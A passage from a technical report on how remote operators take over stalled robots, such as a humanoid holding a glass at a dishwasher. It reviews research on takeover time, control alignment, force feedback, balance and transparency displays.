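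Finally, she has to work out what the robot can still do from its current position. A stopped car can usually go forwards or backwards, but the robot cannot roll away while its left hand is holding the rack, and opening its right hand would drop the glass. It may also have one arm almost straight and the other elbow above the open door. She may have to undo part of the job before she can finish it, by lifting the glass clear, letting go of the rack and then moving the base. She also cannot feel how hard the robot's fingers are pressing.

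This robot's motors still have to hold the glass after it stops, so it is not as safe as a parked car. Some robot hands keep their grip when they lose power and others go slack, so she needs to know which type this robot has before she presses an emergency stop.

### How long it takes to turn to a robot

Olsen and Goodrich of Brigham Young University studied how much time a person looking after several robots needs for each one. Their paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divides the work into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and conveying the plan through the controls.

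Software can nearly eliminate the time an operator spends choosing a robot by picking one for her. Olsen and Goodrich warn that this may lengthen the next part, because she does not know why the software picked that robot. Later experiments give this some support, since people whom the software directed to a particular robot did worse than a mathematical model predicted, possibly because the decision to switch was not their own.

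Acquiring context means understanding the robot's situation. An operator who sees only through a front camera has to remember or search for what is beside and behind the robot. If she manages different kinds of robots, she also has to recall what this one can do. Olsen and Goodrich think acquiring context is probably the main limit on how many robots a person can manage, however capable the robots are.

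Planning depends on how complex the task is and how well the operator understands the robot's abilities. To express the plan, she has to translate a movement she can picture, such as tilting the glass to clear a prong, into control inputs. Olsen and Goodrich expect thinking to take more time than handling the controls, as it probably did in the Karlsruhe experiment with remote operators of cars.

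Olsen and Goodrich do not give times in seconds for the four parts, partly because nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a robot. They propose calculating the total indirectly:

Interaction time = neglect time × (1 − free time) / free time

Neglect time is how long the robot works acceptably without attention, and free time is the share of the operator's time available for other tasks. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and its operator is free 75 per cent of the time, each interaction takes 20 seconds. Researchers estimate free time from how well people do on a second task, such as mental arithmetic, so the result is more useful for comparing two interfaces than for predicting how many seconds an operator will need.

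The university's later experiments also used the term "interaction time", which differs from takeover time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define it as the time a person must spend with a robot to bring it to its best performance. Interaction time therefore continues after the first input and includes something like stabilisation time. It begins with a "switching interval", in which the operator regains awareness of the robot's state and the robot's performance may still be falling.

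Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. When a student left a robot, the computer kept them away from it for a set time and gave them arithmetic problems or a second robot to guide. The researchers recorded how quickly the first robot approached its goal once the student returned. Students who steered with a joystick brought the robot to its best performance much sooner than those who told it what to do at the next junction or marked a series of points for it to follow.

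Some of the joystick users' advantage could come from having had less time to forget. The computer kept them away for 10 seconds at a time, compared with up to 30 seconds for students who gave instructions for junctions and up to 60 for those who marked points. Crandall and colleagues estimated the switching interval from the moment when the robot's performance began to rise substantially, a method they acknowledge may not always be accurate. A student could understand the maze before the robot moved, or push the joystick before understanding it.

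Of these experiments, the closest to the dishwasher is in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), in which robots got stuck. Sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. In some conditions, a beep and a flashing icon signaled that the robot had stopped. Without these signals, people who had marked out a route took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stopped robot than people who were steering it, but the difference disappeared when the signals were present. The average stop lasted no more than about three seconds in any condition.

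Three seconds is probably far too short for the dishwasher. The participants could see the whole maze throughout, had been guiding the same robot a moment earlier, and only had to direct it onward. The robot was also not holding anything.

The operator's previous task also affects takeover time. Experiments have found that switching attention between robots and other tasks can slow people considerably, by an amount that varies with the task. People supervising four or eight simulated robots were faster when they repeated the same kind of action than when they switched to a different one. Switching took longer when the robots were more highly automated, but the number of robots made no difference. An operator asked to take over loading a dishwasher will therefore probably start sooner after loading another dishwasher than after freeing a robot from a doorway.

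### Matching the operator's hands to the robot's

The operator may understand the problem and still be unable to move the robot safely, because her hands and the robot's are in different positions. Suppose she holds two virtual-reality controllers, and the robot's hands copy their positions. The robot's right hand is holding the glass above the rack, and hers is 30 centimetres lower. If copying begins at once, the robot will try to push the glass down through the rack.

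Relative commands avoid this jump. The system records both positions at the moment of takeover and afterwards copies only changes:

Robot's target = robot's position at takeover + scale × (operator's position now − operator's position at takeover)

The robot therefore stays still until she moves. With a scale of 0.5, moving her hand 10 centimetres moves the glass 5 centimetres, which helps when the gap between two prongs is narrow. However, her posture still differs from the robot's. If her palm faces down while the robot's faces sideways, she has to allow for the twist in every movement, and her wrist may reach its limit before the robot's does. The system can reduce these problems by prompting her to turn the controller to match the robot's hand before it connects them.

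Relative commands usually come with a clutch, a button or pedal that connects the operator's hand to the robot and disconnects it. She moves the glass as far as she can comfortably reach, releases the pedal, brings her hand back and presses the pedal again, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. Long movements take several strokes. The operator can also confuse the clutch's two modes. If she wrongly thinks she has disconnected, she may swing the robot's arm when she reaches for something else.

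Another method uses a leader arm, a copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves by hand. Before the takeover, motors move the leader into the robot's posture. The operator then takes hold of it, and the robot follows its movements. She can see and feel how the arm is bent, including the elbow, which helps her judge how far it can still reach. However, the leader can hit her or something on her desk as it moves into place, and it may sag if the motors release before she has a firm grip. Many cheap leader arms lack motors strong enough for this. With these, she has to match the robot's posture herself, and the system should not connect the arms until every joint is close enough.

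The elbow can cause trouble with handheld controllers too. An arm with seven joints can hold the glass in the same place with its elbow in many positions. A controller gives only the position and angle of the hand, so software has to choose where the elbow goes. If it chooses a different position from the one in which the robot stopped, the elbow may swing into the dishwasher door while the glass stays almost still, and a camera pointed at the glass may not show the elbow moving.

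The system can also ramp the commands, which means moving gradually from the robot's posture to the operator's:

Command = (1 − a) × robot's position + a × operator's position

Here a rises from 0 to 1 over a few seconds. If the gap is 30 centimetres and the ramp lasts three seconds, the hand moves at an average of 10 centimetres a second. The operator can stop it at that speed in open air, but it can still break a glass between two prongs. Ramping is safer after alignment, when only small errors remain, than as a substitute for alignment.

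The operator's grip has to match the robot's, separately from the position of the arms. Operators often close a robot's hand by squeezing a trigger. If the operator is not squeezing it when she takes control, the robot may open its hand and drop the glass it is holding, even if both arms are aligned. A safer design maintains the robot's grip until she has squeezed the trigger as far as the robot's fingers have closed, and only then lets her open them.

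All this takes time that the experiments with video clips and maze robots did not include. The operator can study the kitchen while a leader arm moves into position, but when she has to line up the arms by hand, she probably looks at the controls and learns little about the glass.

### Stepping in while a learned policy runs

Many newer robots run learned policies, which are programs that learn from recordings of people doing a task how to turn camera images into movements. Developers often have a person watch the robot and take over when it is about to fail, then use recordings of the corrections to train the policy further.

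These interventions are warm takeovers, because the person was already watching. They should start sooner than cold takeovers, but their takeover time is hard to measure. The robot usually does not issue a takeover request, so there is no clear starting point. Researchers would have to decide from the video when the failure first became visible, and two people could easily choose moments a second or more apart.

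No studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to have measured how long people take to begin these interventions or how often the interventions fail, though some may exist. Developers tend to care more about how often people had to step in and how much the policy improved afterwards. Fewer interventions over time suggest that the policy is improving, but they could also mean that the person has started to trust it and steps in later.

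The crashes on the Swedish test track, where drivers who trusted the automation waited too long to take over, are a reason to take that second possibility seriously. Someone who has watched a robot fumble a glass and recover nine times has good reason to wait the tenth time. Waiting does little harm if the glass is a few centimetres above the rack, but the glass could easily break if it is over a stone floor.

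An intervention can also begin in time but fail. The person may drop the glass when control transfers, or move it somewhere safe but return control with the glass in a position that wasn't in the policy's training data, so that the policy makes the same mistake again. A useful failure rate would count these cases separately, because a faster reaction would not prevent them.

### Operator errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

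The best-known public test of people operating complex robots remotely is the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US defence department's research agency held to encourage work on disaster response. In the 2015 finals, robots had an hour to drive a vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall and complete several other tasks. Operators worked out of sight of the course, and the organisers restricted communication with the robots.

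Videos of robots falling over became famous, and several teams traced falls or lost time to operator errors. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology team blamed its first-day fall on operators who had left the driving controller on, so the robot was still using a foot to drive as it tried to climb out of the vehicle.

These operators were already warm, since they were engineers who had practised for months with their own robot and knew most of the tasks in advance. Their mistakes show which steps people can forget under pressure, but not how long a stranger would need to take over. Someone who has just connected to the dishwasher robot is at greater risk of such mistakes, because she may not know that the left hand is still under automatic control and holding the rack. Robots have improved greatly since 2015, but operators can still make this kind of error if they have to remember which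 functions are on.

### Remote help for household robots

Makers of humanoid robots have begun to say openly that people will do some of the work remotely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO, a household robot that 1X Technologies offered for pre-order, could do only the most basic tasks by itself, such as opening a door, and probably could not handle tasks that took more than 30 seconds.

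For other chores, owners schedule a session in an app, and a 1X employee in California operates the robot. The employee sees and hears the home through the robot, whose ears light up blue during the session. Owners can end a session at any time. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents these sessions as a way to collect the data NEO needs to become autonomous. BGR reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree has also told customers that most tasks will require teleoperation at first.

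A scheduled session avoids much of the difficulty of the dishwasher case. The employee knows the chore before connecting, the robot can start with empty hands, and nobody has to work out what the robot was trying to do. The kitchen is still unfamiliar, but the employee can take as long as necessary to look around.

Taking over is harder when a robot fails while working alone. According to BGR, remote staff operate NEO only at the owner's request. If NEO stopped with a glass in its hand outside a remote session, the owner would have to notice and ask for help, or take the glass away. As household robots attempt longer tasks by themselves, such failures will probably make up more of the remote operators' work. BGR doesn't report how long 1X's employees take to understand the situation or how often they break something, which we would need to know to judge whether such takeovers work.

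## Force, contact and balance that video does not show

The operator of the robot at the dishwasher cannot tell from video how hard its fingers are pressing on the glass, however long she looks. Video shows where things are and how they move, but it does not show forces, and when the robot has stopped, there is no movement from which to guess them.

| What the video hides | Two cases that look the same | What can happen when she takes over |
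|---|---|---|
| Grip force | Fingers that hold the glass firmly or only just | The glass slips as she lifts it |
| Load on the wrist | A full carton or an empty one | The arm sags or the carton pulls free |
| Contact | A glass resting on the rack or a millimetre above it | She presses it into the rack |
| Slip about to start | A dry glass or a soapy one | The first small movement makes it slide |
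| A jammed part | A plate standing between two prongs or wedged there | The arm springs forward when the plate comes loose |
| Weight over the feet | A robot standing still or starting to topple | She reaches forward and speeds up the fall |

When the robot in *Bimanual Telemanipulation with Force and Haptic Feedback through an Anthropomorphic Avatar System* (Lenz and Behnke, 2023) works at a table, its forearm can press against the table where the operator cannot see it. The force sensor at the wrist also misses this contact, which is further up the arm. Lenz and Behnke therefore estimate the total force from the effort in the arm's joints and subtract the wrist sensor's measurement to find the force on the forearm.

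### Why a glass can fall from a hand that looks secure

Suppose the robot holds a glass upright between two opposed fingers, each pressing on it with a force N. Friction at each finger can carry a weight of up to μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on the two surfaces. The glass stays in the hand as long as

2μN > mg

where m is its mass and g is 9.81 m/s². A 300-gram glass weighs 2.94 newtons. If μ is 0.4 and each finger presses with 4 newtons, friction can carry 3.2 newtons and the glass stays. At 3.5 newtons per finger, friction can carry only 2.8, and the glass falls. The difference is about the weight of an egg, and the fingers are in the same place in both cases because glass does not give.

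A glass that stays put in a motionless hand can slip when the operator starts to lift it. A gentle upward acceleration of 1 m/s² raises the friction needed to 0.3 × 10.81 = 3.24 newtons, slightly more than a grip of 4 newtons per finger can provide. If soapy water halves μ, each finger has to press with 7.4 newtons just to hold the glass still.

A takeover can loosen a robot's grip. Many robot hands and arms behave like springs, pushing harder the further they are from their commanded position. If a finger has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and its commanded position is 4 millimetres inside the surface of a glass, it presses with 4 newtons. If the software commands the fingers to stay at their actual position when the operator takes over, that force falls to zero, but the video looks the same until the glass drops.

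A jammed part stores energy in the same way. If the arm has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a prong stops it 4 centimetres above its target, it pushes down with 20 newtons. When the operator tilts the glass off the prong, the hand can jump down by up to 4 centimetres.

### What force feedback adds

People who cannot feel an object tend to grip it too hard. In *Multi-Modal Haptic Feedback for Grip Force Reduction in Robotic Surgery*, six people who moved small pegs by hand used an average grip force of 0.88 newtons, while fifteen people who did the same task with a surgical robot that gave no touch feedback used 2.78 newtons. Gripping about three times as hard does not damage a peg, but it could break a thin glass.

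Someone who takes over a robot faces a question similar to the one tested in *Toward Understanding the Effects of Visual- and Force-Feedback* (Lii, Chen and colleagues, 2010), which is whether an operator can judge a grip by eye. Three operators used a robotic hand to grasp a hard ball, a soft ball and a power drill. In half of the conditions, a device on the operator's hand pulled back on the fingers when the robot's fingers met resistance. After each grasp, the operator said whether it had succeeded, and an experimenter checked by trying to pull the object out.

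With a good view and force feedback, the operators judged nearly every grasp correctly. Without force feedback, as few as 60 per cent of their judgements were correct. Obstructing their view had no clear effect on accuracy, although they could also see a computer image of the robotic hand's posture. The soft ball was the hardest to judge, because it gave way gradually and the operators could not tell when the grip was firm. Force feedback made no significant difference to how long a grasp took, but three operators are too few to rule one out.

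Surgery provides much more evidence. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined 56 studies, with 768 participants, that compared surgical robots with and without haptic feedback (feedback through touch). It reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the average results with and without feedback, divided by the spread of the results. A g of 0.8 counts as large, and positive numbers in the table mean that feedback helped.

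| Outcome | All participants | No surgical training | Novices with medical training | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force applied | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Completion time | 0.83 | 1.21 | −0.24 (not significant) | 0.38 (not significant) |

Peak force alone also fell (g = 0.69). The effect on success was 0.80, but it varied so much between studies that a new study could well find no benefit or even harm. Most of the successes were in identifying tissue by pressing on it, a task in which touch is almost certain to help.

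Experts probably gained less because they had learned to judge force from how tissue stretches and dents. This skill would help little with a drinking glass, which does not visibly bend before it breaks. The experts' results are also uncertain, since the confidence interval for their completion time runs from −0.37 to 1.12, which includes both a modest loss and a large gain.

Force feedback had the greatest benefit for threading a catheter through blood vessels (g = 2.07 for time and 1.72 for force), where surgeons see only poor X-ray or similar images. It had no significant effect on force or time in cutting tasks. This suggests that force feedback helps most when the images are least informative.

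Haptic feedback often makes people gentler without making them faster. In *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*, a randomised experiment with novices, feedback significantly reduced the force they applied. The median time was 32.8 seconds with feedback and 37.3 without, but neither this difference nor the difference in error rates was statistically significant.

Lenz and Behnke found no benefit from force feedback in time or success. Five colleagues who had never used their system picked up a metal bar and a part with a hole, one in each robotic hand, and had five minutes to push the bar into the hole. Four succeeded with force feedback, in 119 seconds on average, and all five succeeded without it, in 123 seconds. Participants found it easier to pick the objects up from the table with feedback, probably because the robotic hand blocked their view of its contact with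 the table. Times varied widely and depended heavily on whether someone lost hold of a part, so the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 with more dexterous robots are similarly mixed. In *An Immersive Virtual Reality Bimanual Telerobotic System With Haptic Feedback* (2025), ten novices moved fragile fruit faster with haptic feedback than with vision alone. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people attempted six tasks, and haptic feedback raised the success rate on all of them, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. The smallest rise is only one extra success in 45 attempts. With haptic feedback, participants moved an egg in 23.6 seconds instead of 27.1 but took 40 per cent longer to pass an object from one hand to the other. They may have been more careful because they could feel when the object was not yet secure.

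A lighter touch can also lead to failure. The system in *DexTeleop-0* (2026) uses touch sensors, or estimates of force, to correct the robotic hand's contact with an object. When novices used it to insert a peg, the thumb pressed with an average of 3.57 newtons and 52 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.86 newtons and 64 per cent for another force-control method. Each method had 25 attempts, so the gap is only three successes. The result is still a good reason to measure force and success together, as the paper recommends.

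### Feeling a rock from orbit

Longer signal delays make force feedback harder to use. In late 2019, the astronaut Luca Parmitano spent two hours aboard the International Space Station operating a rover in a hangar in the Netherlands. He surveyed rocks and collected samples using a device that pushed back on his hand in every direction of movement and rotation. The signal's round trip took 770 to 850 milliseconds, and 1.27 per cent of the data was lost (Panzirsch, Pereira and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring planet geology through force-feedback telemanipulation from orbit*).

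If touch feedback arrives 0.8 seconds late, an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second could push 8 centimetres into a rock before the operator feels the contact. To limit this, the system described in ESA's *Ground-based rover’s touch shared with astronaut in space* tracks how much energy the operator puts in and never lets the robot give out more. Pushing on after hitting a rock would take energy the operator had not supplied, so the arm slows at once. The operator feels the rock later and can then decide whether to push it.

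This showed that one trained astronaut could work with force feedback over a long delay, but not how much the feedback helped him. Astronauts had tried simpler versions before. *European Astronaut Uses 'the Force' to Control Rover from Space* describes how Andreas Mogensen used force feedback from orbit in 2015 to insert a peg with a rover on Earth.

Weightlessness may change how useful the feedback is. *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024) reports that early tests with a simple joystick found no significant difference between orbit and the ground. But *Teleoperating Robots from the International Space Station* (Weber, Balachandran and colleagues, 2019) concluded from experiments with a cosmonaut that designers need to adjust the assistance for people working in weightlessness.

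Force feedback can mislead an operator on Earth as well. If a robot sets a metal vase down hard, the force she feels moves her hand, which moves the robot, and both her hand and the robot can start to shake. Lenz and Behnke's system detects the shaking and cuts the feedback to a tenth of its strength within 0.8 seconds. She then briefly feels much less force than the robot is exerting.

### Force as colour, sound and vibration

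Devices that push back on the hand are expensive and can be cumbersome, so designers often convert force into another signal. In *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me*, Shim, Lee and colleagues (2026) displayed force in an augmented-reality headset, either by colouring the robot's fingertips or by drawing arrows whose length and direction indicated the force. Fifteen people used two robotic hands to lift a paper cup, carry it 45 centimetres and set it upright, three times with each display and three times with none.

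| Result of 45 attempts | No force display | Colour | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| Cup creased | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Cup dropped or not upright | 18 | 15 | 23 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 65.7 | 45.8 | 39.7 |

The displays reduced the workload, and the number of creased cups differed significantly between the three conditions. The differences in drops and in overall success could be due to chance. If the arrows did cause the extra drops, the friction formula could explain why. An arrow shows N, how hard the finger is pressing, but the operator also needs to know μ and m to judge whether that is hard enough.

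In a second task, 14 of the participants lifted a box by openings on its far side, which they could not see. Arrows alone did not help. Participants succeeded in 16 of 28 attempts with them and 17 without them. Making the virtual image of the box transparent near the fingers raised the number of successes to 22, and adding arrows raised it to 23. The method requires a three-dimensional model of the object, made in advance, and a marker attached to the object, so it would not work on unprepared objects such as a stranger's dishes.

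*SwapBot* (2026) also displayed touch signals on a screen, for people using a robot to brush and cut. People worked faster and succeeded more often with its interface than with a general virtual-reality tool, but the two differed in more than the touch display.

A sound whose pitch rises with grip force leaves the operator's eyes free, but it can convey only one or two quantities at a time. Bergholz and colleagues excluded sound and visual substitutes from their analysis and recommend comparing them directly with real force feedback.

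Vibration is cheap and easy to build into a controller. *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (2026) compared vibration with air pressure for signalling a grasp. Participants moved, dropped and broke about as many cubes with either, although the type of signal affected how aware they felt of the robot's state. *Remote Surfaces at Your Fingertips* (2026) tested a touchscreen that changes how rough the glass feels. The 21 participants responded 72 milliseconds faster with it than with a visual force cue, but followed a path no more accurately. That gain is small when someone taking over needs several seconds to understand a scene such as a kitchen.

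Robots without touch sensors can estimate force from motor current, because a motor draws more current when it pushes harder. In Lenz and Behnke's system, when the current in a robot finger passes a set threshold, a brake in the operator's glove stops her finger from closing further. She can feel that the robot has hold of something but not how firmly. Friction in the gears hides small forces. Some hands also have gears that stay locked without power, so a hand that has already gripped a glass may draw almost no current, however tight its grip is.

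### Why a robot that looks balanced may be falling

A two-legged robot also has to keep itself upright. When it stands still, it won't fall as long as its centre of mass, the average position of its weight, is above its support area. The support area is the ground that a rubber band would enclose if stretched around both feet.

A moving robot can fall even though its centre of mass is still above its feet. Engineers check for this with the capture point. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) defines it as a point on the ground where the robot has to keep its centre of pressure, the point at which the floor in effect pushes back, in order to come to a stop. If the robot's weight stays at a constant height, the formula is

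capture point = x + v/ω, with ω = √(g/h)

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v is its horizontal speed and h is its height. As *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) explains, a robot whose capture point is inside the support area can recover without a step. Otherwise it has to step, and it falls if it cannot put a foot down far enough away.

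Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and 3 centimetres in front of the middle of its feet, and its toes are 12 centimetres in front. A still image would show the centre of mass above the feet, 9 centimetres behind the toes. If the robot is drifting forward at 0.4 metres a second, ω is 3.3 per second and the capture point is 0.03 + 0.4/3.3 = 0.15 metres in front, which is 3 centimetres beyond the toes. Even if the robot presses down with its toes as hard as it can, its centre of mass passes them 0.29 seconds later. At half that speed, the capture point would be 9 centimetres in front, and the robot could stop without moving its feet.

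The operator usually sees through a camera on the robot's head, so she may not see its feet at all. In those 0.29 seconds, the view moves forward by about 10 centimetres, which she could easily mistake for the start of a step.

Hidden loads also affect balance. If a 60-kilogram robot holds a 5-kilogram box 50 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass is 5 × 50/65 = 3.8 centimetres further forward. That uses up almost half of the 9 centimetres, and an empty box would look the same on video. The robot may also be leaning on a worktop with one hand, and lifting that hand could then tip it over.

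### Why the machine balances itself

No remote operator could reliably prevent a fall that takes 0.29 seconds, because people need about that long to respond to a picture they are waiting for. Network delay gives the error more time to grow. In the same model, the distance between the capture point and the centre of pressure grows by a factor of e^(ωt) over time t if nobody corrects it. An error of 1 centimetre would grow to 1.7 centimetres during the 155-millisecond round trip on the Swedish test track for remote driving, and to 14 centimetres during the 0.8-second delay between the space station and the rover.

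Software on the robot can correct its balance hundreds of times a second, so a separate controller can balance the legs while the operator controls the upper body with force feedback. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, describes this approach. It works well for someone who has just connected, because the robot stays up while she looks around. But if she reaches too far or pulls too hard on a stuck door, the robot may have to step to keep its balance, and its feet may land on something she has not noticed.

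Some researchers have instead connected the operator's whole body to the robot's balance. A machine applies force to her torso in proportion to the mismatch between her movement and the robot's. She feels drag if the robot cannot keep up with her, and a push if it is ahead.

In *Dynamic Locomotion Teleoperation of a Wheeled Humanoid Robot Reduced Model* (Wang and Ramos, 2021), people steered a simplified model of a wheeled humanoid by tilting their bodies. All of them could do the tasks after practice, and force feedback improved their performance. They used two styles of control, and the feedback helped each differently. *Bipedal Robot Walking Control Using Human Whole-Body Dynamic Telelocomotion* (2022) applies a similar method to walking on two legs. *Dynamic Mobile Manipulation via Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation of a Wheeled Humanoid* (2023) uses it to free the operator's arms for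 handling objects while driving.

These systems let a person contribute skill to movements that are hard to program, such as throwing one's weight behind a heavy object. They are poorly suited to cold takeovers because the operator has to strap herself in and practise, and her posture when she connects may not match that of a robot that is already leaning.

### Finding out by moving

Even with good sensors, an operator cannot know everything about the grip in the first seconds. Force readings can be off, since Lenz and Behnke calibrate their wrist sensors for the weight of the hand but do not correct for drift during use. The operator also cannot tell from the readings of a steady grip how close the glass is to slipping, because friction supplies only as much force as the weight requires until it reaches its limit. Unlike the people who lifted the paper cups, the operator in the kitchen did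 not pick up the glass herself, so she has no memory of how heavy or slippery it seemed.

She can learn some of this by trying a small movement. Squeezing slightly harder is a sensible start with a drinking glass but a mistake with a paper cup. Raising the glass a few millimetres shows its weight at the wrist and whether it moves with the hand.

The robot could make some of these tests unnecessary by recording forces as it works. If it measured 2.94 newtons when it first lifted the glass, and the wrist now carries only 2 newtons, the rack is probably supporting the rest. Without that record, the operator has to lift the glass clear of the rack to find out, which is the movement most likely to make it slip.

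## Displays and briefings that speed up understanding

If the robot at the dishwasher displayed the forces it had recorded, its operator could skip a risky test lift. Displays and briefings can give her four kinds of information that she would otherwise have to get by searching the video or moving the arm.

| What the aid supplies | Example in the kitchen | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | An outline around the glass and the prong it touches | She overlooks a plate outside the outline |
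| What happened before | A list of the robot's last five actions | The list omits a plate that the robot pushed without noticing |
| What the machine is doing and why | "Stopped: unexpected contact" | The stated reason is wrong |
| What the machine proposes | "Lift the glass, then move right" | She approves it without checking |

Taking in an aid also costs time, so it speeds up understanding only if she would have needed longer to find the answer herself.

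### Marking where to look

A remote operator may spend much of her first look working out what on the screen caused the takeover request. In *Far Out*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, Graf (2024) tried marking the cause on the video. Software labels each part of the camera image as road, car, sky and so on, and a second program draws a new picture from the labels alone. The display puts a warning sign where the picture differs from the camera image, because the labels there are probably wrong. For example, the software may have mistaken traffic cones for something else.

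Fifteen people viewed a simulated junction where roadworks blocked an automated car. They had 7 or 10 seconds to look, with or without warning signs, and then answered questions about the scene.

| Viewing time | Correct answers without signs | Correct answers with signs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 10% | 40% |
| 10 seconds | 37.5% | 80% |

People with signs scored about as well after 7 seconds as people without them after 10. Each percentage comes from only four or five people and every trial used the same junction, so the three-second saving is a rough estimate at best. The signs may also have directly shown some of the answers.

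Graf's signs drew attention to roadworks that people could already see. The boxes in the German shuttle experiment did more, because they revealed road users hidden by fog and so brought collisions back down to the clear-weather rate. But operators can come to depend on the boxes, and may then turn into the path of a cyclist the sensors missed. Shading the areas that the sensors cannot cover would at least warn operators where a road that looks empty may not be.

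### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far a display shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided this information into three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situational awareness:

- Level 1 is the machine's current state, its goal and the action it intends. In the kitchen, this could be "Placing glass in upper rack. Stopped."
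- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the action, including the limits the machine has to respect, such as "Contact force too high to continue."
- Level 3 is what the machine expects to happen and how sure it is, such as "Lifting will probably clear the prong. Plate behind may be wedged."

Chen and colleagues do not claim that every situation needs all three. Under time pressure, an operator might need only the proposed action and its expected result. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, an Australian defence review, notes that nobody had tested this.

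*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the main tests of the model. Participants directed unmanned vehicles on simulated military missions. For each mission, a program recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Sometimes the alternative was better, and participants had to notice this. The program showed the plans alone, the plans with reasons such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, or the plans with both reasons and uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. The first row of the table is calculated from the results Bhaskara gives.

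| Information shown | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

When people saw only the plans, they did little better than chance if the recommendation was wrong. Adding reasons helped them both accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, while adding statements of uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad ones. The extra text did not slow their decisions or increase their workload.

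Two features of the experiment favored the method. The reasons and uncertainties on the screen were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, but a robot that has failed may also report the wrong cause. Participants had also been following the vehicles and reading reports before each decision, so they already knew much of what an operator who has just connected would have to learn.

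### When more information did not help

In a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes, people guided a convoy through a simulated city while a program recommended route changes. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the program gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, they accepted more wrong recommendations than with the reason alone, and the benefit over giving no reason was no longer significant. Decision times did not change.

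The age of a fog report should matter to anyone deciding whether to avoid the fog, but participants probably did not know how much weight to give it. Wright and colleagues suspect that stating the age made the advice ambiguous. The message "Report may be out of date" might have worked better than a number alone.

More information can also slow people down. In an earlier experiment by Wright's group, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers with a robot. They spent longer at each checkpoint when they saw reasons or predictions, and those who saw both used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons.

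van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally favourable but uneven picture. Nine of them measured situational awareness. Some found an improvement and others no effect, as did an earlier test with a simulated robot in an infantry squad, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*. Workload rose in only two of the 17, in one of them apparently because people had more text to read. Response times became shorter in some experiments and longer in others.

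The review's most useful evidence for designers comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. When the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, operators detected more faults and responded to them faster. When separate displays showed information about an automatic system running the whole plant, operators noticed fewer deviations, possibly because they were looking at those displays instead of the plant. In the kitchen, a label beside the glass is therefore better than a status page on another screen.

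The nuclear operators also rated their awareness higher when a message stated both what had failed and why, but not when it covered only what had happened.

Later work is consistent with the review. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency* (2023), greater transparency was associated with better awareness and performance and lower workload. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis on automatic collision avoidance, found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload. But 12 of the 17 reviewed experiments used students or other non-experts, and in six of them participants only watched the automation. None of this evidence shows how quickly someone can read such information while taking over a machine they have never seen.

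### An interface that doubled the time

Graf's thesis also tested a full takeover interface for remote operators. The interface marked obstacles, predicted the paths of other road users, and showed a map, the vehicle's status and a laser scan of the surroundings. Eighteen people examined recorded street scenes in which an obstacle or a closed road had stopped an automated car. They pressed a button when they understood the situation well enough to take over.

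The interface improved participants' understanding of the scene, raising their score on questions about it from 31 to 51 per cent. However, they took longer with it, averaging 35.1 seconds compared with 17.0 seconds without it. They reported the same workload in both cases.

People without the interface felt ready after 17 seconds, although they could answer fewer than a third of the questions. A designer who judged the two versions by takeover time alone would have chosen the one without the interface, even though it left people knowing less.

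Graf fitted an equation to the results:

Awareness score = 0.36 + 0.005 × seconds before takeover

From this, Graf estimates that an average operator could need up to 50 seconds to reach a score of 60 per cent. Time explained only 19 per cent of the variation in scores, so the equation is a poor guide to how long any one operator needs. It also seems to describe only the trials with the interface, because it predicts a score of about 44 per cent after 17 seconds, and people without the interface scored 31 per cent in that time. If it does describe only those trials, people learned more per second with the interface and also chose to keep looking for longer.

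Participants valued the marked obstacles, the predicted paths and the laser scan. They found the map too prominent, and the Karlsruhe participants had similarly rated it the least relevant item on their dashboard. Removing the map from the first screen would probably save some seconds with little downside.

### What people did when an expected alert was missing

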